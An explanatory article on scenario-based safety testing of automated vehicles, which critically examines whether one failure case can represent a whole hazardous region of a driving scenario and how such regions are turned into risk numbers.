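# What a hazardous region found in a driving scenario shows about the safety of an automated vehicle

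## Regions of failure in a driving scenario, and what a safety claim is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. A manufacturer must show that an ADS is safe enough before putting it on the road, and test miles alone are unlikely to be enough. *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a vehicle in the United States would have to drive 11 billion miles before anyone could say with enough confidence that it outperforms human drivers on fatal accidents by a set factor.

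Engineers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, one type of traffic situation at a time. They take a situation such as a car cutting in from the next lane, vary it over thousands of runs, and look for the variants in which the vehicle fails. These variants are often similar to each other. A vehicle that brakes too late for a car cutting in 35 m ahead will probably also brake too late at 34 m. A connected set of variants in which the vehicle fails is a hazardous region, which some papers call a hazardous domain or a failure region.

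SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. The term automated driving system (ADS) usually refers to levels 3 to 5, where the system does all of the driving, but *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses it for systems at every level. At level 3, a person must still be ready to take over. A level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, handles its own failures within stated conditions, and level 5 has no such limits. Most ADS pass their data through sensing, perception, planning and control modules. A fault in any of these can make the vehicle brake late, so a test of the whole vehicle does not by itself locate the cause.

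The stated conditions are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the makers designed the system. An ODD might be motorways in dry weather at up to 130 km/h, though in practice its limits are less precise. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) write in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that they know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

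### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

A scenario is a short stretch of traffic, typically around ten seconds long. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail, and the scheme has stuck. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a carmaker that used the middle level to specify scenarios for a lane-keeping system. On a motorway cut-in the levels look like this:

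- **Functional scenario.** A description in words: the automated vehicle drives in the left lane of a motorway, and a car in the middle lane cuts in ahead of it. Safety experts can discuss this, but no simulator can run it.
- **Logical scenario.** The same situation as parameters with ranges. In the version that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, simulated, the automated vehicle starts at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The other car starts 30 to 110 m ahead at 20 to 30 m/s and takes 2 to 3 seconds to change lane.
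- **Concrete scenario.** One value for each parameter, say 50 m, 22 m/s and 2.5 seconds. Only at this level can a simulator or a test track execute the scenario.

The parameter space of a logical scenario is the set of all combinations of values the scenario allows. Here it is a three-dimensional box with infinitely many points, each a possible test. Menzel and colleagues also let engineers attach probability distributions to the ranges, and add conditions that link parameters, such as a lane width that varies with the radius of the curve. These additions are optional, and a logical scenario without them contains no information about how often a given cut-in happens on real roads.

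Turning a verbal description of a scenario into parameters leaves out some of the conditions it covers. "A car cuts in" includes cut-ins in rain, at dusk and with a lorry close behind, but the three parameters above describe none of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues assume that no logical scenario fully reflects the functional scenario it is derived from, because nobody can list every relevant parameter.

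### When a run counts as hazardous

According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), a concrete scenario becomes a test case when engineers add pass and fail criteria. The usual criterion is a safety metric, which is a number computed from the run, and a threshold that separates hazardous runs from safe ones.

The best-known metric is time-to-collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) defines it as the time until two road users collide if both move as a model predicts, or infinity if the model predicts no collision. For two cars in one lane at constant speeds, it is the gap divided by the speed difference. If the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car travelling at 20 m/s enters its lane 30 m ahead, time-to-collision is 30 m / 10 m/s = 3 seconds.

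Another metric is the deceleration needed to avoid the crash. If the car ahead holds a constant speed, this equals the squared speed difference divided by twice the gap. In this example that is 100/60, or about 1.7 m/s², which is mild. If the ADS does nothing for two seconds, the gap shrinks to 10 m and the required deceleration rises to 5 m/s². Half a second later it is 10 m/s², roughly the most that tyres can deliver on dry tarmac. Because such values change during a run, engineers have to reduce them to one score, often the worst value reached. Westhofen and colleagues see no way of doing this that is best for every metric and purpose.

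A run can be hazardous even if nothing collides. Wu and colleagues score their runs with DNDA, a measure of the drivable area left to the vehicle. It reaches 1 in a collision, and they count everything above 0.8 as hazardous, so a run that peaks at 0.85 is a failure without a collision. Counting near misses gives a safety argument more data. Collisions are rare, and Westhofen and colleagues point out that an argument based on them alone would have a very small sample and large random variation.

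The drawback is that the label "hazardous" depends on the metric and its threshold. Time-to-collision works well when one car follows another. It works poorly at junctions, because a simple prediction model rarely puts two vehicles at the same point at the same instant, and the metric is infinite when no collision is predicted. It also has no natural threshold, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the need for one among the weaknesses of time-based metrics. A threshold that suits a human driver may not suit an ADS. Any choice will label some harmless runs hazardous and miss some dangerous ones, and moving the threshold reduces one error while increasing the other.

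A simplified cut-in illustrates how much the size of a hazardous region depends on the threshold that defines it. Suppose the automated vehicle travels at 30 m/s, and another car enters its lane at 20 to 30 m/s with a gap of 30 to 110 m. If a variant counts as hazardous when time-to-collision at the moment of entry is below 4 seconds, the hazardous variants form a small triangle where the gap is short and the other car is slow. This triangle covers 1.6 per cent of the parameter space. With a threshold of 6 seconds, it covers 9.4 per cent, six times as much, although the traffic and the vehicle are the same.

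### The search for failures

There are too many variants to run them all. With thirty values per parameter, three parameters require 27,000 runs and four require 810,000. A failure-region search is more selective, using earlier results to choose the next tests. Algorithms differ in the details, but the search loops through five steps, which Wu and colleagues' method illustrates.

1. **First samples.** The algorithm draws a batch of concrete scenarios at random from the parameter space.
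2. **Simulation.** A simulator runs the ADS through each of them, and the safety metric turns each run into a score.
3. **Surrogate model.** The algorithm trains a cheap model on the finished runs to predict the outcome of runs that nobody has made yet. Wu and colleagues train two, one on the scores and one on bird's-eye pictures of the vehicles' paths.
4. **Choice of the next tests.** The algorithm divides the space into subspaces and rates each by how dangerous its runs have been, how badly the surrogate predicts them and how thinly the tests cover it. Wu and colleagues add a bonus for subspaces that contain both hazardous and safe runs, since the edge of a region must pass through those.
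5. **Stopping.** The loop goes back to the simulator until the budget runs out or a stopping rule ends it.

The fourth step has to balance two aims, because an algorithm that only seeks high scores will map the first region it finds in great detail and may never find another, while one that only fills gaps is little better than random testing.

Surrogates reduce the computation the loop needs, but they can be wrong. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) warns that they may fail to capture strongly nonlinear perception and control, and can lose accuracy when operating conditions shift. Errors do limited harm when engineers use the surrogate only to choose where to test, because the simulator then supplies the real result. They matter more when engineers use the predictions as results, as Wu and colleagues do when they estimate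 the hazardous share of the whole space from predicted scores on a fine grid.

The raw test results would be a worse basis for that estimate. The search deliberately concentrates its tests around failures, so failures make up a larger share of the tests than of the parameter space. Finding 600 hazardous runs out of 2,000 in such a search would not show that 30 per cent of the possible cut-ins are hazardous.

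*From Research to Practice* (2026) reviewed testing methods with industry practitioners, including an adaptive sampling technique of this general kind that approaches rare failures through a series of less rare intermediate levels. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques and named scenario spaces with many parameters as a key limitation.

### From single failures to a region

A search gives engineers a list of points with scores. They can construct the region from that list in several ways.

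Clustering groups failing points that lie close together. Wu and colleagues cite Mullins and colleagues, who in 2018 ran a standard clustering algorithm, MeanShift, on the hazardous scenarios from their tests. When one axis is in metres and another in seconds, the analyst must choose how to measure distance across them, and a change of scale can merge two groups or split one.

A classifier uses the safe runs as well. It learns to predict whether a point is hazardous, and the region's edge is the surface where the prediction changes from safe to hazardous. Batsch and colleagues drew performance boundaries this way in 2019. The edge is interpolated between the tested points, so its accuracy depends on how densely the tests lie there.

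Wu and colleagues prefer to describe failure regions as boxes because irregular outlines make it hard to state a region's extent or calculate its size, especially in many dimensions. In each subspace, they find the lowest and highest value of every parameter among the failing runs and draw a box between those limits. They then merge boxes that overlap or that come from neighbouring branches of the search. A box can be described by its limits alone, such as "gap from 31 to 49 m, speed from 20 to 24 m/s".

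Boxes are convenient but inaccurate wherever the true region is not box-shaped. The triangle in the simplified cut-in fills half of the smallest box around it, so half of the box is labelled hazardous but is safe. With three parameters, a region that cuts off a corner in the same way fills one sixth of its box. A box can also leave out hazardous cases, because it ends at the outermost failing test, while the true edge lies somewhere between that test and the nearest safe one.

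### Claims, arguments and evidence

A region on a plot does not by itself show whether a vehicle should be on the road. Manufacturers address that question with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go to market. Regulators increasingly rely on safety cases, most recently in UN Regulation No. 185, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

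A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement of what is safe and under which conditions. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and road data. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, including the assumptions this depends on.

*When and How Severely* (2026) gives a short example of a safety case for a driving model with noisy sensors. The claim is that the model's planning stays within its safe conditions in each tested scenario. The argument sets separate limits on the amount of noise and the share of severe outcomes. The evidence is a measured noise limit for each scenario, with a confidence interval, and a measured rate of severe outcomes. A scenario passes only if both values stay within bounds, and the assumptions are listed separately. The noise limits differ by scenario because a single limit for all six was too strict for four of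 them.

The argument is usually the weak part, because it draws a general claim from a finite number of tests. Riedmaier and colleagues distinguish testing, which checks a finite set of concrete scenarios, from falsification, which looks for a scenario that breaks a requirement. Even if every test passes and no counterexample turns up, they write, safety across the whole ODD remains unproven. Formal verification could in principle prove it, but does not yet scale to systems this complex. Riedmaier and colleagues also say that one of the main difficulties of scenario-based testing is getting from what happens in one scenario to the average risk on the road, such as fatal accidents per kilometre.

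### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Most failures in a cut-in search involve no broken part. The radar works and the software runs as written, but the vehicle still brakes too late. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these hazards, which come from an incomplete specification or from insufficient performance, such as a camera that misses a car in low sun. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

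ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios in an ODD by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the four areas as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. For known hazardous scenarios, the standard relies mainly on verification, which means checking that the components and the complete vehicle do what they should. Unknown scenarios need other methods, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions exploratory driving in real traffic and long-term fleet tests. The developers must then show that the residual risk, which is the risk left after all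 safety measures, meets a criterion they set beforehand, and they must give an argument for releasing the system.

A failure-region search moves scenarios from unknown to known. When it finds a hazardous region, those variants move from area 3 to area 2, and a successful repair of the ADS then moves them to area 1. Runs that turn out safe move from area 4 to area 1. The scenarios that remain in area 3 are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues trace unknown critical scenarios either to an unknown combination of known factors or to a factor that nobody had considered, and a search over a fixed set of parameters can find only the combinations.

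Engineers and researchers interpret a hazardous region found in a scenario in four ways. Wu and colleagues conclude from their cut-in experiment that all failures in a region have one cause, so a single case can represent the rest. Others estimate a probability of failure by weighting the region's variants by how often they occur in traffic. The region's edge can also be treated as the limit of safe operation, beyond which the ADS should slow down or not drive at all. On the most cautious interpretation, the region proves that the ADS can fail in this scenario and supports no further claim.

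## The view that one case can stand for a whole region

If every failure in a region has the same cause, engineers can analyse one of them, find the fault and treat the others as repeats. This would save a lot of work, because a search can return hundreds of failing runs, and *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes tracing such failures to the decisions behind them by hand as slow and laborious.

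Assuming that one case can stand for a whole region is a reasonable starting point. If the same software brakes too late in two nearly identical cut-ins, the failures are unlikely to come from unrelated faults. Because the region is connected, an engineer can move from any failure in it to any other through similarly small changes to the scenario, without passing through a safe variant.

Larger collections of failures also suggest that many failures come from few faults. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) found roughly 200 different failures in each of two simulated motorway drivers and sorted them into about 12 patterns per driver. In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied 144 simulated accidents. The accident types they could trace to a setting in the driving software cover 137 of the accidents and involve only nine settings. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked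 Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study by Garcia and colleagues that sorted 499 bugs in the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware into 13 kinds of root cause. Some test tools already use this idea. For example, *scenoRITA* (2021) clusters violations with similar features and removes the duplicates.

The chain of small steps can break, however. Driving software has many thresholds, and near a threshold a tiny change in gap or speed can make the software take a different branch. Two faults can also affect overlapping parts of the parameter space, so that their failures form a single region with no safe variants separating them.

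### The cut-in experiment

Wu and colleagues at Tongji University state the one-cause claim explicitly and base it on their cut-in experiment. They tested the driving system that comes with Virtual Test Drive, a commercial simulator. The automated vehicle starts at 30 m/s, and the other car begins its lane change three seconds later.

All the failures found in the search's 2,750 runs fell into one region. To see what they had in common, Wu and colleagues picked the two failures furthest apart and compared how the vehicles moved. In the first, the other car started 31.48 m ahead at 23.53 m/s and took 2.96 seconds to change lane. In the second, it started 48.72 m ahead at 20.03 m/s and took 2.02 seconds.

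In both runs, the other car was entering or already in the automated vehicle's lane at 4.5 seconds, but the automated vehicle held its speed and began to brake only when the lane change was almost complete. Wu and colleagues inferred that this delayed response caused both hazards. They concluded that failures within a region "share the same hazard generation mechanism", and that analysing one scenario per region is therefore enough.

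Choosing the most distant pair was sensible because, if the cause changed gradually across the region, a difference would be most likely to show between the two ends. But two points can be far apart in the parameter space and still describe almost the same event on the road.

### How different the two cases are

Simple arithmetic, which Wu and colleagues do not give, shows that this happened here. If both cars keep their initial speeds, the time until they meet is the starting gap divided by the speed difference. The first three rows of the table are the published values, and the other four follow from them.

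| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 31.48 m | 48.72 m |
| Speed of the other car | 23.53 m/s | 20.03 m/s |
| Duration of the lane change | 2.96 s | 2.02 s |
| Speed difference | 6.47 m/s | 9.97 m/s |
| Time to contact from the start | 4.87 s | 4.89 s |
| Gap left at 4.5 s | 2.4 m | 3.9 m |
| Share of lane change done at contact | 63% | 93% |

The gaps differ by 17 m and the speeds by 3.5 m/s, but the longer gap almost exactly offsets the higher closing speed, so the times at which the automated vehicle reaches the other car differ by only 0.02 seconds. The timing would be nearly the same in any variant where the gap is about 4.88 times the speed difference, such as one with a gap of 40 m and a speed of 21.8 m/s. The runs differ mainly in the lane change. At contact, the first car would still be crossing into the lane, while the second would be almost fully inside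 it.

Other pairs of cases would have tested the claim harder. One corner of the box around the two cases combines the shorter gap, 31.48 m, with the slower car, at 20.03 m/s. There the cars draw level after 3.16 seconds, when the lane change has barely begun, so the other car would be steering into the automated vehicle's side. At the opposite corner, with a gap of 48.72 m and a speed of 23.53 m/s, they draw level after 7.53 seconds, and the other car would have been fully in the lane for at least 1.5 seconds before contact. If the vehicle fails at both corners, braking a little late is a poor explanation for the first failure, and the second must involve a much longer delay.

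Wu and colleagues do not describe runs at these corners, and either corner could be safe. But they describe the failures from a separate grid of tests as rectangular in distribution, which suggests that some failures lie well away from the 4.88-second line. Those failures are the ones to compare with the two published cases.

### What two matching cases can establish

Suppose one failure in five had a different cause from the rest. Two cases drawn at random would both have the common cause 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so two matching cases would be the likely result. Two random cases with the same cause show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that at most 78 per cent of the failures in the region have a different cause. With 30 matching cases the limit falls to about 10 per cent, and with 59 it falls to 5 per cent.

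Wu and colleagues did not draw their cases at random, so these figures do not apply directly to those cases. Extreme cases are more informative than random ones if the cause changes steadily from one end of the region to the other, but less informative if a second cause operates only in a small area in the middle or in a corner. Either way, the evidence comes from one region, one scenario and one driving system, while the conclusion covers hazardous regions in general.

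The method that draws the regions gives no reason to expect a single cause in each one either. It merges boxes by position and search branch, including some that do not touch, and does not use information about what the vehicle did.

For example, a vehicle's planner might ignore other cars until they have crossed the lane marking, and its brake controller might limit deceleration to 4 m/s². The first fault matters most when the gap is short, and the second when the other car is much slower. The two sets of failures would overlap, so the method would draw one box around them, and most of the runs would look like late or weak braking. Engineers who analysed one case would find one fault and leave the other in the vehicle.

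Wu and colleagues already had data that could help separate such cases. They use the surrogate model trained on pictures of the vehicles' paths to choose tests and predict results, but not to group the failures.

### From late braking to a cause

"Late braking" describes what the vehicle did, but the fault behind it could lie in any module. For example, the system may have detected the other car too late or expected it to stay in its lane. According to *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), such faults are hard to locate because a small error in an early module often shows up only later in the chain, and a failed test rarely stops at the point where something went wrong.

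Feng and colleagues, for example, tested an open-source research system called LAV. Its code makes the vehicle brake fully if a camera model's estimated probability that braking is necessary exceeds a threshold, or if the vehicle's planned path crosses the predicted path of another road user. Someone watching the vehicle stop could not tell which condition had applied.

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the scenario again. ROCAS, a tool by Feng and colleagues, automates this in four steps.

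1. It replays the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of all road users.
2. It leaves the driving software alone and looks for the smallest change in the surroundings that prevents the accident, such as moving one car or switching one traffic light. This identifies the trigger.
3. It compares the messages that the software modules exchanged in the accident run and in the accident-free run, and selects the module where the two first diverged.
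4. It restores the original surroundings and looks for the smallest change to that module's settings that prevents the accident. The vehicle must still drive as before until shortly before the accident, because otherwise a setting that stopped it from moving at all would count as a solution.

In one of the accidents, LAV stopped unnecessarily in the middle of a roundabout. When Feng and colleagues removed a red truck ahead of the vehicle, it drove on. The truck looked enough like a red light to raise the camera model's braking probability to about 0.2, above LAV's threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also let the vehicle continue. Raising its speed limit did not, which rules out the speed limit as the cause of the stop.

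The 144 accidents fall into 12 types according to the vehicle's behaviour, the consequence and the traffic situation. ROCAS found a setting responsible for ten of these types. The same braking threshold was responsible for two of those ten, the stop for the red truck and a stop on a curved road where LAV read the wrong traffic light. One cause can therefore produce failures that look unrelated and would probably lie in separate regions, or even separate scenarios.

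Similar accidents can also have different causes. Four of the types are collisions at intersections with the same software, Apollo 7.0, but a different setting causes each one. In one, Apollo treats a slow car as stationary. In another, it switches back and forth between overtaking and yielding until it is too late to stop. These accidents show that a collision at an intersection reveals little about its cause, but they do not refute the claim that a region has one cause, because they do not come from the same parameter space.

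For the remaining two types, ROCAS found a trigger but no setting, because the driving software lacked a necessary feature, such as a way to avoid cars approaching from the side. Even when changing a setting prevents an accident, the original setting was not necessarily the fault. For example, a higher braking threshold might make LAV miss real red lights. Feng and colleagues checked for side effects on 200 slightly altered scenarios, and every changed configuration completed more missions than the original, but they leave it to engineers to work out why a setting matters. ROCAS can identify only the trigger in an end-to-end system, where one neural network handles the whole task, because it needs separate modules to find a setting.

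Failures from a simulated search are well suited to this kind of analysis. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* notes that ROCAS depends on a scenario that engineers can replay in simulation, and every point in a hazardous region is such a scenario. Wu and colleagues could have made braking start earlier in both of their cases and checked whether the hazard disappeared.

### Accidents with several causes

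The one-cause claim also assumes that each failure has a single cause, but Sun and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. Their tool, ACAV, analyzes recordings without rerunning anything. At each critical moment, it compares the system's predictions with what the other cars did. If the system had marked the other car as ignorable or predicted a different path for it, ACAV attributes the error to prediction. If the predictions were right, it checks the decision to yield or overtake, then the planned speed, and finally whether the vehicle followed its plan.

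Sun and colleagues applied ACAV to 110 accidents involving Apollo and found causal events in 103. The other seven were minor scrapes. The 103 accidents had 264 causal events, or about 2.6 each. This is partly due to the weather, since all the accidents happened in rain or snow and ACAV recorded a loss of control in every one. Without the losses of control, 161 events remain, or about 1.6 per accident.

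The causes also vary among accidents of the same type. At most 24 of the 34 diagnosed rear-end accidents involved a wrong prediction of another car's path. A label such as "rear-end collision" therefore covers failures that need different repairs.

To check ACAV's accuracy, Sun and colleagues planted eight known faults in Apollo, one at a time, and recorded 1,206 accidents. ACAV correctly diagnosed 96 per cent of the accidents with a prediction fault and 86 per cent of those with a planning fault. Many of the errors came from planning faults that set off two or three linked events at once. For example, one planted fault made the vehicle overtake any car near it, which required high speed, and on a wet road the vehicle then skidded. Engineers could prevent such an accident by correcting the decision to overtake or by limiting the speed in rain, so either the decision or the speed could be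 called the cause.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) proposes classifying each execution of each module as a cause of the violation, not a cause, or undecidable, instead of giving a single verdict on the whole run. With records like these, engineers could test the claim that a region has one cause by checking whether the same module goes wrong in the same way in every failure in the region.

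### How often variants keep the original cause

In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) started instead with single failures, created variants and counted how often the original mechanism still occurred. A mechanism here is more specific than an outcome such as "collision". For example, a car partly blocks the route and the planner does not slow down.

Researchers took 30 failures of Autoware that an automatic test generator had found. They used large language models to propose a mechanism for each failure from the recorded data, and then to suggest variants with other road users, routes or weather that should preserve it. Two doctoral students reviewed 180 of the variants after simulation. They judged that 65 clearly preserved the mechanism, 34 were borderline, and 81 did not preserve it. Many of those 81 did not fail. Only 94 of the 180 variants triggered any failure, so at most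 69 per cent of the failing ones clearly repeated the original mechanism.

These variants differ from each other far more than neighbouring points in a cut-in scenario, so 69 per cent is not an estimate for a hazardous region. The mechanisms were also hypotheses that nobody had tested by intervention. The study still shows that a repeated outcome is weak evidence of a repeated cause, even when the variants were designed to repeat it.

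The results for simpler failures give Wu and colleagues some support. When the original failure involved a single kind of violation, 62.5 per cent of the variants clearly kept its mechanism, compared with only 5.6 per cent when it involved three kinds, such as a collision together with a red-light violation and a lane departure. A cut-in between two cars on an open motorway is closer to the simple end of this range.

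### Grouping failures by behaviour or by rules

Before looking for causes, engineers can also sort failures by what happened. Humeniuk and colleagues turn each failing run into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes in the same lane, collision". They measure the distance between two runs as the number of events they must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, and cluster the runs by that distance. They chose events because comparing positions and speeds can make two nearly identical cut-ins look different when one car is slightly further to the side.

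This is how they reduced about 200 failures per driver to about 12 patterns. In one pattern, the tested vehicle fails to brake for a slowing car ahead. In others, it moves into a lane without enough room, or copies the other car's lane change and hits that car. All of these occurred in a simple setting with two cars on a two-lane road. The patterns still describe behaviour, and a failure to brake can have any of the same causes as late braking.

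The result also depends on which events the analyst chooses to record. Wu and colleagues' two cases would have almost the same sequence, a cut-in followed by a near or actual collision. The side contact in the corner of the box would too, unless the list of events distinguishes a cut-in ahead from a cut-in alongside, as Humeniuk and colleagues' list does.

Decision rules can also describe a group of failures. Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, describe a method by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues that trains decision trees on finished tests. A tree splits the parameter space one condition at a time, such as whether the gap is below 50 m, into boxes labelled as likely or unlikely to contain failures. An engineer can read the path to a box as a rule, for example that the vehicle tends to fail if the gap is below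 50 m and the other car is slower than 24 m/s.

Such a rule shows where the failures occur but not why, though it can suggest what to investigate. If the rule never uses the duration of the lane change, that parameter probably has little influence. If a single condition on time to contact separates failures from safe runs better than conditions on gap and speed, the system's reaction time is an obvious possible cause.

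The boxes can also be wrong because, as Sorokin and Kerscher point out, a tree's straight cuts often take in areas with no tests or with tests that passed. They replaced the trees with support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries, and tested both methods on an automated parking system with a pedestrian crossing its path. With 1,000 tests each, the new method found 93 distinct failures on average, the trees 69 and random testing 28. Two failures counted as distinct if they differed in how close the vehicle came to the pedestrian or how fast it was going at that moment, so the 93 failures could still have a single cause.

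Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, learn readable rules that recognise failures caused by invalid or unrealistic inputs. Their models reached an average accuracy of 83 per cent on case studies from networks and from systems that combine software with physical machinery. Part of a hazardous region may likewise consist of traffic that could not occur. Other failures may come from the simulator, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that these can lead engineers to investigate flaws in the simulation instead of defects in the vehicle. An engineer who judges a mixed region by one case may pick one of these spurious failures and dismiss the real ones with it.

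### A stronger test of the one-cause claim

For the cut-in region, engineers could begin by drawing 30 failing runs at random. They could then add the failures with the shortest and longest times to contact, and some pairs of neighbouring points on either side of the region's edge, one hazardous and one safe. The two runs in each pair differ very little, so it is easier to see what changes the outcome. Cao and colleagues likewise treat a variant that no longer fails as evidence of where a failure mechanism ends.

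For each run, the engineers would record when the system detected the other car, when it predicted the lane change, when it decided to brake and when the brakes responded. If the delay arises in the same module every time, that module is the likely cause. They would then change only that module, for instance by making it recognise the lane change half a second after it begins, and rerun all the cases. As a control, they would separately change something that should have no effect. The correction has to come early because, at constant speeds, only 2.4 m and 3.9 m remain at 4.5 seconds in the two published cases.

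If the hazard disappears in every run, the region probably has one dominant cause. If it disappears in 24 of 30, the other six are where to look for a second fault, and their positions in the parameter space may help identify it.

A second analysis to look for another cause seems justified because engineers who wrongly assume there is only one may repair it and declare the region safe while the second fault remains, although retesting the whole region after the repair would probably expose it. If there is only one cause, the second analysis only wastes some time.

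### Other uses of a single case

A single failure can be useful even if it represents no other case, most simply as an illustration. A plot of the vehicles' paths in one run explains a hazard to managers and reviewers faster than the region's parameter limits do. The choice of case affects the impression readers get, so engineers should say whether they show a typical failure, the worst one or the first one found.

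A search can also look for the most likely failure. Adaptive stress testing, which *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites, uses reinforcement learning to find likely failure events. Humeniuk and colleagues describe the learning agent's actions as disturbances in the simulator. The most likely failure is a good candidate for the first repair, but identifying it requires a model of how often each disturbance or parameter value occurs. Wu and colleagues' ranges do not include these frequencies, so their results do not show which of the two published cases is more likely on a real motorway. Even the most likely failure may account for only a small part of a region's total probability.

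Testers can also start a new search from a single case. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, look for near misses in simulated drives and then test small variations of each. Their method exposed 129 per cent more failures than random testing and 38 per cent more than an existing failure predictor. This supports the idea that dangerous variants lie close together, but it does not show whether they have the same cause.

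Engineers also keep failures as regression tests, which they rerun after each software change to see whether an old fault has returned. One fixed case is an unreliable test, because a small change elsewhere in the software can shift the timing enough for the vehicle to pass even though the fault remains. Cao and colleagues created their variants for this reason, but found them hard to produce. For nine of their 30 failures, no variant in the first round clearly kept the original mechanism. Another 132 attempts, which used feedback from the earlier ones, produced a variant that did so for only three of the nine.

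Finally, engineers reconstruct real crashes and test whether an automated vehicle would have avoided them. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, selected 143 crashes between two passenger cars in China from 2017 to 2023. Zhou estimated the cars' speeds from video and used software to reconstruct their movements before the crash. In the simulation, Apollo replaces the rear car's driver.

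Zhou used the reconstructions to set ranges for the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the front car's braking. Zhou then combined these ranges into one rear-end scenario with 60,480 variants, rather than testing each crash separately. The setting combines common features: a straight road with six lanes, a dry surface, clear weather, daylight, no traffic lights and an unobstructed view. If these features occurred independently, only about 3 per cent of the 143 crashes would have had all of them.

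## The view that a region can be turned into a number

Engineers who find the fault behind a hazardous region know what to repair, but not how much the region matters. The repair is urgent if such cut-ins happen every day in real traffic, but other faults may come first if they happen once in a million kilometres. A safety case also needs a number for the remaining risk, so that it can be compared with a limit.

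Engineers turn a hazardous region into a number by calculating either its share of the parameter space or the probability that the vehicle fails in real traffic. They can calculate the share from the search alone, but the probability also requires data on how often each variant occurs.

### The region's share of the parameter space

The parameter space for the cut-in that Wu and colleagues simulated covers 80 m of gap, 10 m/s of speed and 1 second of lane-change duration, so its volume is 800. The box between their two published cases measures 17.24 m by 3.5 m/s by 0.94 seconds, a volume of 56.7. If every variant in the box counts as hazardous, the hazardous region is 7.1 per cent of the space.

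The share of tests passed is closely related to this number. If engineers draw their tests evenly from the whole space, the share that fail estimates the region's share of the volume. Otherwise, the share passed depends on how they chose the tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, treats each test as a pass or a failure and looks for the smallest set of tests that gives enough coverage and precision. One of its coverage rules requires all combinations of two or three influential factors. Such a set guarantees variety, but a rare combination can count as much as a common one, so passing 95 per cent of the tests does not mean that the vehicle can handle 95 per cent of real situations.

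The volume share also depends on the ranges. If engineers extend the largest gap from 110 m to 190 m, the space doubles and the box's share of it falls from 7.1 to 3.5 per cent, although the vehicle fails in the same cut-ins. A manufacturer could halve its reported failure share by adding long gaps at which failure is almost impossible.

The share of the space that a region fills also depends on the scale used. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, describe a cut-in by the reciprocal of the gap, which puts the rare short gaps in the tail of the distribution. Short gaps take up more room on that scale, and the same box fills 15 per cent of the original space.

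### Why some researchers prefer volume

In *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) chose the volume share because it avoids two problems with estimating a crash rate. To estimate a crash rate, engineers need to know how other road users behave in every type of situation, and such data are expensive to collect and incomplete. Dangerous behaviour is also so rare that a simulation of normal traffic hardly ever produces it. The volume share ignores probabilities, so engineers need no traffic data, and a dangerous scenario is as likely to be selected as any other.

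One experiment simulates a car following another in a single lane, with gaps of 5 to 100 m and speeds of 0 to 40 m/s. A run counts as dangerous if time-to-collision falls to 1 second or less. The share of dangerous runs was 3.6 per cent when runs lasted 0.2 seconds and 17.2 per cent when they lasted 5 seconds, because a longer run includes every danger of the shorter one and leaves time for more. Run length is therefore another choice that changes the result even when the vehicle is the same.

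Zhou and colleagues concede that the volume may have no explicit physical meaning, since it includes many dangers that no vehicle could avoid. They use it to rank vehicles and warn against comparing it with crash rates. The difference between two vehicles' crash rates depends only on the scenarios that one handles and the other does not. If those scenarios are about equally probable, the vehicle with the smaller dangerous volume also has the lower crash rate. They expect this to hold approximately for two good vehicles, which should differ only in rare borderline cases.

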